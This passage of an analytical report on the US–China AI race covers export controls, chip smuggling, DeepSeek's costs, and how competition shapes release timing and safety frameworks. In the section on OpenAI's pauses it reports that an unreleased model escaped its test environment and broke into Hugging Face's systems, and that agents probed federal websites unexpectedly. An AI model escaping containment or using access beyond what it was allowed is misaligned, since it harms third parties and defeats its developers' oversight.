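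Those promises also made the later cuts easier to justify. Jacob Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, thought optimists had sold the programme to Congress during a panic over Japan. He said pursuing AI with the methods of the day was like rowing to the moon, because extra rowers wouldn't help. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

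*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) notes that commentators call such periods of pessimism and low funding an AI "Winter". The one that followed the 1980s programs also had other causes. Companies were finding expert systems expensive to maintain, and ordinary workstations were replacing the specialized computers that AI researchers had favored. The downturn would probably have come even without Japan's program, but it would have been milder if less money and fewer promises had come before it. *ARPA and SCI*, a Gwern.net review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that it was too early for many of the Strategic Computing Initiative's goals.

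### What carries over to the present

The episode is a good reason to distrust budget speeches as evidence about a rival. Cooper told Congress about a Japanese threat that he privately discounted, and many Americans mistook an open research project for a bid to dominate computing. People could make similar mistakes today about Beijing's interest in general AI. Such fears can still be justified, though. Chinese developers now sell competitive models, whereas ICOT had almost no customers.

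In the 1980s governments paid for most long-term research, so one official at DARPA could shrink a whole field. Today five American companies spend as much as the entire Strategic Computing budget, adjusted for inflation, in little more than a day. If the US government lost interest in AI, these companies could continue, but they would be in trouble if investors lost interest too.

The biggest difference from the 1980s is that spending driven by fear of a rival is now much more likely to bring general AI closer. Schwartz was right that the AI methods of his day did not scale. Adding rules to an expert system made it harder to maintain and didn't make it generally smarter. Language models, however, have improved fairly steadily with more compute and data. Schwartz's objection to simply adding more effort still applies to any ability that needs a new method.

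## Chip export controls: slowing a rival and its side effects

A government can also improve its position in the AI race by slowing a rival. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict which AI chips Chinese companies can buy and which machines Chinese factories can use to make their own. Export controls are laws that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a license for it.

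### Who controls each step

An AI chip passes through several countries. Nvidia or AMD designs it in the United States, TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan, and usually a South Korean company supplies the fast memory that sits beside it. TSMC depends on foreign machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Japanese companies lead in machines that coat and develop silicon wafers, and American companies lead in many of the machines that etch and inspect wafers.

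Under the foreign direct product rule, American law also covers goods made abroad with American technology. Every advanced chip factory uses some, so Washington can stop TSMC from selling a chip to a Chinese customer. It has less power over chipmaking machines, because a Chinese factory that can't buy an American one may find a Japanese or Dutch substitute. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China. In 2023 it also began requiring export licenses for some older ASML models, and Japan did the same for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment. The American update of December 2024 offered exemptions to countries with matching controls, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*. The Republic of Agora (2024) describes how toolmakers in other countries have used the American restrictions to win Chinese customers.

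### How a chip falls under the rules

The main test is a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832, above the main limit of 4,800.

The original 2022 rule restricted a fast chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which calculates as fast as the H100 but exchanges data more slowly. American officials later said such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", as quoted in The Republic of Agora (2025). Manufacturers could also sell chips whose data exchange speed buyers could change after purchase, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*.

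In October 2023 the United States stopped using connection speed to decide which chips to restrict, as Access Partnership's *Biden Administration expands semiconductor export restrictions* explains. The new rules also added a lower tier that, for most chips, starts at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368.

| Date | American action |
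|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines for China |
| October 2023 | Closes the gap that allowed the H800 |
| December 2024 | Restricts fast memory and blacklists 140 more companies and organizations |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declines to enforce |
| April 2025 | Requires a license for the H20, which stops sales |
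| July 2025 | Tells Nvidia that it will license the H20 after all |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow sales of the more powerful H200 |
| January 2026 | Begins reviewing H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts the renting of chips in other countries to Chinese companies |

The decisions on the H20 and H200 make little sense on technical grounds. The administration blocked the H20, then eight months later approved the H200, which has almost seven times the H20's total processing performance (TPP) and the same TPP as the H100. The reversal followed trade talks with Beijing and months of lobbying by Nvidia, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

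The January rule requires a Chinese buyer to screen its own customers and an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States on their way to China. Many in Congress still disliked the policy. That month a House committee voted 42–2 for a bill to require licenses for certain chips, Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports.

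### Whether the licensed chips arrived

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US Commerce Department licensed the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, which had asked for more than 3.4 million, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Chinese customs then held up most of the approved chips.

ByteDance and Tencent received their first licensed Nvidia H200 chips in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Stan (2026) therefore overstated the delay in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, which said on September 19 that the licensed chips were still not moving. By November, according to unnamed sources cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), several large internet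 companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and some 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

Nvidia's accounts support the smaller number better than the larger one. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At roughly $30,000 per chip, that is about 80,000 chips. The Hong Kong stockpile would be worth over seven times as much, so either Nvidia sold most of it in other quarters or the sources overestimated it. Kress added that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China but didn't explain why.

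### How large the computing gap is

Researchers compare chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same rated processing power. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Google alone had a quarter of the world total, about 5 million H100-equivalents. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would raise China's share to around 8%, though neither figure for China is a direct count.

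The size of individual data centers matters for training as well as for total computing capacity. One of Huawei's data centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee.

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI has compared its output with Nvidia's:

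| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Speed of the best current chip, in trillions of 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 | 13,500 |

Huawei produces less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. This ratio doesn't measure the gap between the United States and China, because Nvidia sells to many other countries and China has other chip designers.

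Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, so the best AI chips keep stacks of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor. Chinese factories make little of this memory. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used South Korean memory and processors made by TSMC, much of which Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. If Huawei has only Chinese memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

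China also has trouble making advanced processors. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC has to print fine circuits in several passes with older equipment, which is slower and spoils more chips. SMIC surprised US officials in 2023 by making a fairly advanced phone processor this way. But TSMC's best process fits about twice as many transistors into the same area, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to last until at least 2030.

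Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Its chips may also offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a trained model answers users. This fits reports that Beijing wants companies to run their models on Chinese chips and save foreign ones for training.

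CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, under which a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output, though both sources put Huawei far behind.

### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took most of his team's computing power, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He gave Chinese companies less than a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders have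 similarly lowered their expectations.

A Huawei executive has claimed the opposite, that Chinese chip companies have largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Huawei sells chips, so it has an interest in saying this. Developers also have an interest in reporting a shortage, since doing so can bring subsidies or excuse a weak model, but their purchases support their claim. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no license, for over $35 billion.

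Software is part of the reason Chinese developers prefer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. The delivery company Meituan says it nonetheless trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, along with leaked remarks by Liang about Huawei's systems. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips are good enough to train a large model, and the main question is how many China can make.

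### Ways around a shortage

Chinese companies can rent restricted chips in another country without importing any. The speech-recognition company iFlytek did this early on, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. The practice was generally legal until November 2026, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule against it. According to the notice (BIS, 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This is unusual and suggests that the White House didn't want to leave the subject to the Commerce Department, which had licensed the H200s.

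*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rule requires a license to supply chips to any data center, wherever it is, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China. TPP measures processing power, and 12 million is about that of 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, and data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. Most buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries now need licenses for the chips themselves.

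Smugglers usually work through buyers in countries that may import the chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in total by the end of 2025. The median estimate would be about a third of China's total computing power. The controls still have an effect because smuggling is expensive. By October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China, three times the price a year before.

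A third way is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. DeepSeek showed how well this works when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its R1 model, to turn smaller open-weight models into capable reasoners. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models without permission. Distillation saves a follower much of the cost of discovering what works, but it is a poor way to take the lead because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

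### DeepSeek's chips and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported that the main training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. The company later said that turning V3 into R1, the model whose release shook American technology stocks, cost another $294,000. Neither figure includes salaries, earlier experiments or the price of the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips and that its servers had cost more than $1 billion.

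Some people took V3 as proof that export controls fail, because a Chinese company had built a model close to the American leaders' with a few thousand second-rate chips. The shortage may even have helped by forcing the company's engineers to use chips more efficiently. For example, they set aside part of every H800 to manage the slow connections between chips.

Others see the same facts as evidence that chips still matter. The H800 was limited only in its connections to other chips, and DeepSeek could buy it legally because the 2022 rule was badly designed. Wccftech's *House CCP Committee’s Chair* reports that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, also credits the H20 with a significant role in DeepSeek's rise. The H20 was also legal to buy at the time. DeepSeek's success is therefore a poor test of controls that keep chips out.

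The two sides disagree most about whether better training methods replace computing power, letting a country with few chips catch up, or multiply its effect, so that a rival with ten times as many chips can copy the methods and stay ahead. The second view seems closer to the truth for the most advanced models, because DeepSeek published its methods and rivals can copy them. But the first view is right about any fixed level of ability. Once a model of a certain quality takes only 2,000 chips to train, export controls can't keep a competent team from building one, though they may still limit how many people can use it.

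### China's counter-measures

Beijing also restricts foreign chips. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending in July 2025, because Washington had blocked them. When American licenses arrived that August, Chinese officials were already discouraging companies from buying. They have treated the H200 the same way, and total approvals may come to fewer than 200,000 chips. The chips reportedly held in Hong Kong equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026, so Beijing is giving up much computing power now to guarantee customers for its own industry.

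China also controls materials that its rivals need. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) reports that China responded to the American update of December 2024 by restricting exports of critical minerals to American military users. China also refines around 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of motors and precision machines. In April 2025 it began to require licenses to export seven of them. That October it announced much broader rules, similar to the American foreign direct product rule, which would have covered foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. China suspended the October rules a month later as part of a trade truce in which the United States also suspended some of its export restrictions.

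China can retaliate against chip export controls by restricting rare earth exports, but this doesn't replace the chips it can't buy. A rare earth shortage would hurt carmakers and weapons manufacturers long before it stopped AI training in the United States.

### Russian computing under sanctions

Sanctions have hurt Russia more than China because Russia has no equivalent of SMIC. Its two best-known processor families, Elbrus and Baikal, were designed in Russia but made by TSMC, which stopped in 2022. Russian factories can make only chips that are decades behind. The American rule on rented computing also applies to companies from Russia, which, like China, is under a US arms embargo. The sanctions probably have a negligible effect on when general AI arrives, since Russia was far from the frontier before they began.

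### The effect on the overall pace

Export controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by months. China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if smuggled chips made up a third of the total. The 879,000 licensed chips would have raised that by some 44%. If doubling compute advances developers by a little over five months, the licensed chips would have advanced them by less than three months, and all 3.4 million chips that companies requested would have advanced them by about seven. These estimates assume that developers would have used the same share of the new chips for training as of their existing ones.

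Supporters of the controls hope that a longer lead gives American developers time to be careful. After a classified briefing in April 2026, the chairmen of two House committees said the controls had strengthened America's advantage in the "AI Arms Race" (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). They wanted to secure that lead and didn't mention using it to slow down. However far behind China is, an American company that delays a release to test it loses ground to other American companies. A longer lead therefore makes developers more careful only if something else, such as a common rule, holds all of them back.

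Critics argue that the controls push China to build its own supply. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips as already running popular models and beginning to train new ones. Beijing already wanted chip independence when it set up its first national chip fund in 2014, but the American controls gave Chinese companies a much better reason to buy from Huawei. Whether this outweighs the slowdown depends largely on when general AI arrives. If it arrives before 2030, Huawei will probably still be short of memory and good processors. If it takes until 2040, the controls may have helped create a competitor that Washington can no longer restrain.

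The controls could also make the race more dangerous. A government cut off from a technology may conclude that the technology is decisive, and in the formal models governments spend more when they think the prize is bigger. In the model by Stafford and his coauthors, a hostile follower takes the greatest risks when it is fairly close behind. The controls could therefore make China more cautious if they push it well back, but leaky controls may keep it close enough to take those risks and add to the hostility.

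Export controls don't do much to delay the first general AI if an American company builds it. They may even bring it slightly sooner, because when memory and factory space are scarce, Nvidia can use what would have gone into chips for China to make chips for American customers.

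## How competition changes when models are released and how long they are tested

Competition can bring a model into use sooner without speeding up the research behind it, because a company can choose to test the model for less time before releasing it. In the formal models of competition, a close rival often makes a developer less careful. Evidence about real releases comes mostly from leaks, company statements and launch dates, and the rivals involved are usually American.

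### From a trained model to a release

After training a model, a developer tests whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers. Outside evaluators may repeat some of these tests or run new ones. The developer then adds safeguards, such as software that blocks dangerous requests, and often lets employees and selected customers use the model before releasing it to the public.

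OpenAI's main rulebook for this process is its Preparedness Framework. The version introduced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes to such harm, so it also needs safeguards during development. A group of safety managers reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject that recommendation, subject to oversight by a board committee. These leaders also have to think about customers and investors.

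A company in a hurry can give testers fewer days, or have them test the model while engineers are still changing it. It can replace experts with automated tests or skip the period of limited access. A shorter schedule can be just as careful, since testers can work in parallel and software can run thousands of test questions overnight. But people need time to think of new ways to misuse a model, and extra computers don't help much with that.

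Some checks now come earlier in development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training. A model that can use tools may do damage during training, before its release.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. About a week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman called it impressive in a post, promised much better models and added, "we will pull up some releases", as quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). He was saying that a Chinese model would change OpenAI's release schedule. But DeepSeek was a private company, and his post didn't mention China's government.

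It is much less clear that OpenAI released anything early. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* suggested that Altman might mean o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had already unveiled. In December 2024 the company said it would release a smaller version, o3-mini, around the end of January, and it released it on January 31. The full o3 was supposed to follow shortly afterwards but didn't appear until April 16. Altman may have brought other products forward, but neither of these models came out ahead of its announced schedule.

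### Shorter tests at OpenAI

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources for safety testing. Eight people told the newspaper that staff and other groups had recently been given just days to evaluate models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers got less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. It lists three American companies, Google, Meta and xAI, among the competitors OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of.

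OpenAI's head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder. In the framework it published four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its tests have to keep up. That is a fair argument for automating tests, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't give its human testers more time.

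METR, a nonprofit that tests how well models work without human help, said it had access to early versions of o3 about three weeks before the release. This is longer than the "days" the newspaper reported, so access probably varied between groups. The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change, because OpenAI had to develop many of its tests for that model and could reuse them later. Still, complaints from eight people are good evidence that the company was testing more hurriedly than before.

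### The code red

Google released Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025. On December 1, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to his staff. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told employees to delay other work, including autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The code red was to last eight weeks. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman on competition in general: "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen." Google had declared a code red over ChatGPT three years earlier (Goldman, 2025).

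OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the model was not a direct result of the code red. Ten days is surely too short to develop a model, but the memo could have led OpenAI to release it sooner. The Verge had reported before the launch that OpenAI was bringing GPT-5.2 forward from later in December.

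This is better evidence of an accelerated release than Altman's post about DeepSeek, and the rival was Google, another American company. The memo also said that OpenAI would delay work on agents and advertising to move resources to ChatGPT.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex as part of an effort to regain its lead in AI programming. Altman said it was the first model to reach the company's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. A watchdog group alleged that the release violated SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish and follow safety rules. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Under such a law, whether a hurried release is legal can depend on how the company worded its own safety rules.

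### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

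The argument for the exception is that a safeguard does little good if the same dangerous ability is available elsewhere. For example, if anyone can download a model that explains how to build a weapon, ChatGPT's refusal to do so mostly inconveniences honest users.

In Goldman and Kahn (2025), *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, the physicist Max Tegmark was among those who criticized the change. The danger is a race to the bottom. Suppose three developers have the same exception. If one releases a model carelessly, the second can loosen its rules, and the third can then cite both to justify doing the same. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective keeps it from becoming the least careful company, but that company could still lower everyone's standards.

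That company could be Chinese. Users can remove many of the safeguards from an open-weight model, so a capable enough release from Hangzhou or Beijing might meet OpenAI's condition the day it came out. OpenAI could then loosen its safety rules in response to a foreign company's release, without any government involvement.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do in any case from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" on its own.

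Anthropic's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen. It promises to keep the stricter measures if it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

OpenAI can relax one of its rules if a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic has a recommendation that it will treat as a commitment if its rivals behave well. Anthropic's approach could in theory support mutual restraint, but only if someone can check what the others are doing. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework also describes some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and warns that the company's adoption of the rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

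In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models". But he thought it was better to drop the commitments openly than to break them quietly later. A promise to pause matters most when a company has strong reasons not to pause, so outsiders can't rely much on one that lapses when competitors press ahead. Anthropic argues that pausing alone may not make the world any safer. The disagreement is partly about whether rivals would follow, and several companies did hold back in 2026.

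### The restriction on Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave selected organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software first. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with the June release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

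The public waited about two months for access. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic could probably wait that long without losing its lead in that ability. A company only a few weeks ahead would have found it harder to wait. Limiting access also saves computing power, so caution may not have been Anthropic's only motive.

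### OpenAI's pauses and what they cost

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then found that it couldn't rule out critical hacking ability in another model, Astra, and said on August 7 that it would slow Astra's development. On August 18 it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

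A second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) instead dates the decision to September 25, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites. OpenAI's dates are more likely to be right.

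The two pauses together lasted less than four weeks, and some research continued during the first. The monitoring that OpenAI added may delay the company more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored, so monitoring everything would leave it with a sixth less computing for other purposes. If compute otherwise grew fivefold a year, that would cause a one-time delay of about 1.4 months. The actual delay should be shorter, because OpenAI monitors only part of its computing.

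OpenAI wrote that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it doesn't appear to have lost its lead. It released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after slowing the model down, and Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) credited Astra with helping to secure the company's lead. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Astra used so much computing that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company already turning customers away loses fewer sales by delaying its next model.

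Like OpenAI, Anthropic paused. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August, Anthropic argued its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed its planned safeguards. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents reported in late July. It had removed the promise to pause from its policy only months before the pause, so a company's written rules are an imperfect guide to what it will do.

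When two leading companies both pause for a few weeks, neither falls far behind the other, but a company that pauses alone for six months could fall much further behind.

Competition may even have encouraged the pauses. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the two companies as competing to show the most concern about safety while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. Both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. More than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop a way to slow AI development if necessary. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused. Experienced researchers are scarce, so losing them could hurt a laboratory more than losing two weeks of training.

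Altman said in September that the shift toward safety would have a downside but would be worth it to maintain confidence in American companies, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). He also discussed a voluntary pause with rivals, which suggests that he didn't want to accept that downside alone. By November, OpenAI was arguing that a laboratory that holds back on its own can fall behind, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

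### What launch dates can prove

OpenAI now releases models more often. Almost 29 months passed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but only 13 between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. In the six months after GPT-5, the company released GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex. But version numbers are partly a marketing choice, and OpenAI released other important models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including o1 and o3. If reasoning methods let it improve models without major training runs, its releases would have become more frequent even without competitors.

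Pairs of launches by rivals can look like cause and effect:

| Launch | Later launch by a rival | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | DeepSeek's preview of R1, November 20, 2024 | 69 |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 20, 2025 | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, January 29, 2025 | 9 |
| DeepSeek's R1, January 20, 2025 | OpenAI's o3-mini, January 31, 2025 | 11 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5.2, December 11, 2025 | 23 |

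OpenAI had announced the timing of o3-mini a month before R1 came out, so its release 11 days after R1 is not evidence of a reaction. The reports about GPT-5.2's schedule are better evidence of a reaction than the 23-day gap. Alibaba's launch looks like a reaction because it came on the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday. The most likely cause was DeepSeek, which is based in the same city.

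DeepSeek's preview followed o1-preview by ten weeks. A new kind of model sometimes appears first in the United States, with a Chinese version some months later. The delay depends mostly on how long the work takes, so it doesn't show that Chinese companies schedule their launches around American ones.

Companies may also release models close together because they get new chips around the same time or read the same research. A company can also hold a finished model for weeks and launch it on the day of a rival's announcement. Rivalry would then explain the release date, but it would not have shortened testing.

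Launch dates can also suggest the opposite effect, that Chinese competition makes American companies more careful. In July 2025, Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years to allow more safety tests, on the same day that Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2. OpenAI released its model on August 5. But launch dates alone don't prove either effect.

Stronger evidence would come from comparing the testing a company had planned before a rival surprised it with the testing it did afterwards. Outsiders rarely see such plans, and developers don't routinely publish how many days each evaluator had. Sometimes outsiders can see only that a safety document was late. Google, for example, published its first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it began offering the model in March 2025, but it may still have finished its tests before the launch.

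### Requests from governments

China's government has directly delayed releases. Developers must register chatbots with regulators, who check them largely for illegal and politically sensitive content, before offering them to the public. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 but couldn't open it to everyone until the end of August. Industrial policy can also cause delays. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei chips, and that technical problems with the chips had delayed its release.

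In August 2026 the Trump administration was working on a voluntary process for evaluating models before release, but many details were still unclear. When OpenAI slowed Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan, which suggests that the government had not asked for the delay.

In September 2026 President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot. This could discourage a company from waiting, but it isn't a request to release a particular model sooner, and neither Condon nor Axios describes such a request. OpenAI did not resume training its most capable models until October 1.

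## Which developer is closest to general AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the strongest models that outsiders can test, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Which of the three American companies leads depends on the test. A lead on tests doesn't necessarily mean that general AI is near.

### Counting the months

The capability gap between two developers can be measured as the time since the leader first reached the follower's current score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures it this way, using an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, a gap of about three months. Claude Fable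 5.2 had the top score overall, 368.

The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. Because the gap changes even when nobody releases anything, gaps at release are easier to compare. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when it came out this month.

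Raschka compared open-weight models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, but a Chinese company could have a better model whose weights it has not released. The gap also doesn't predict how long Moonshot will need to get from 337 to 368.

Most other estimates of the gap are longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry at Epoch AI, covers only hacking and computer defense. So does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a DeepSeek model on a suite of benchmarks. Epoch AI has also averaged the gap on its general index.

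| Source | Models | Subject | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | December 2026 | 3 months |
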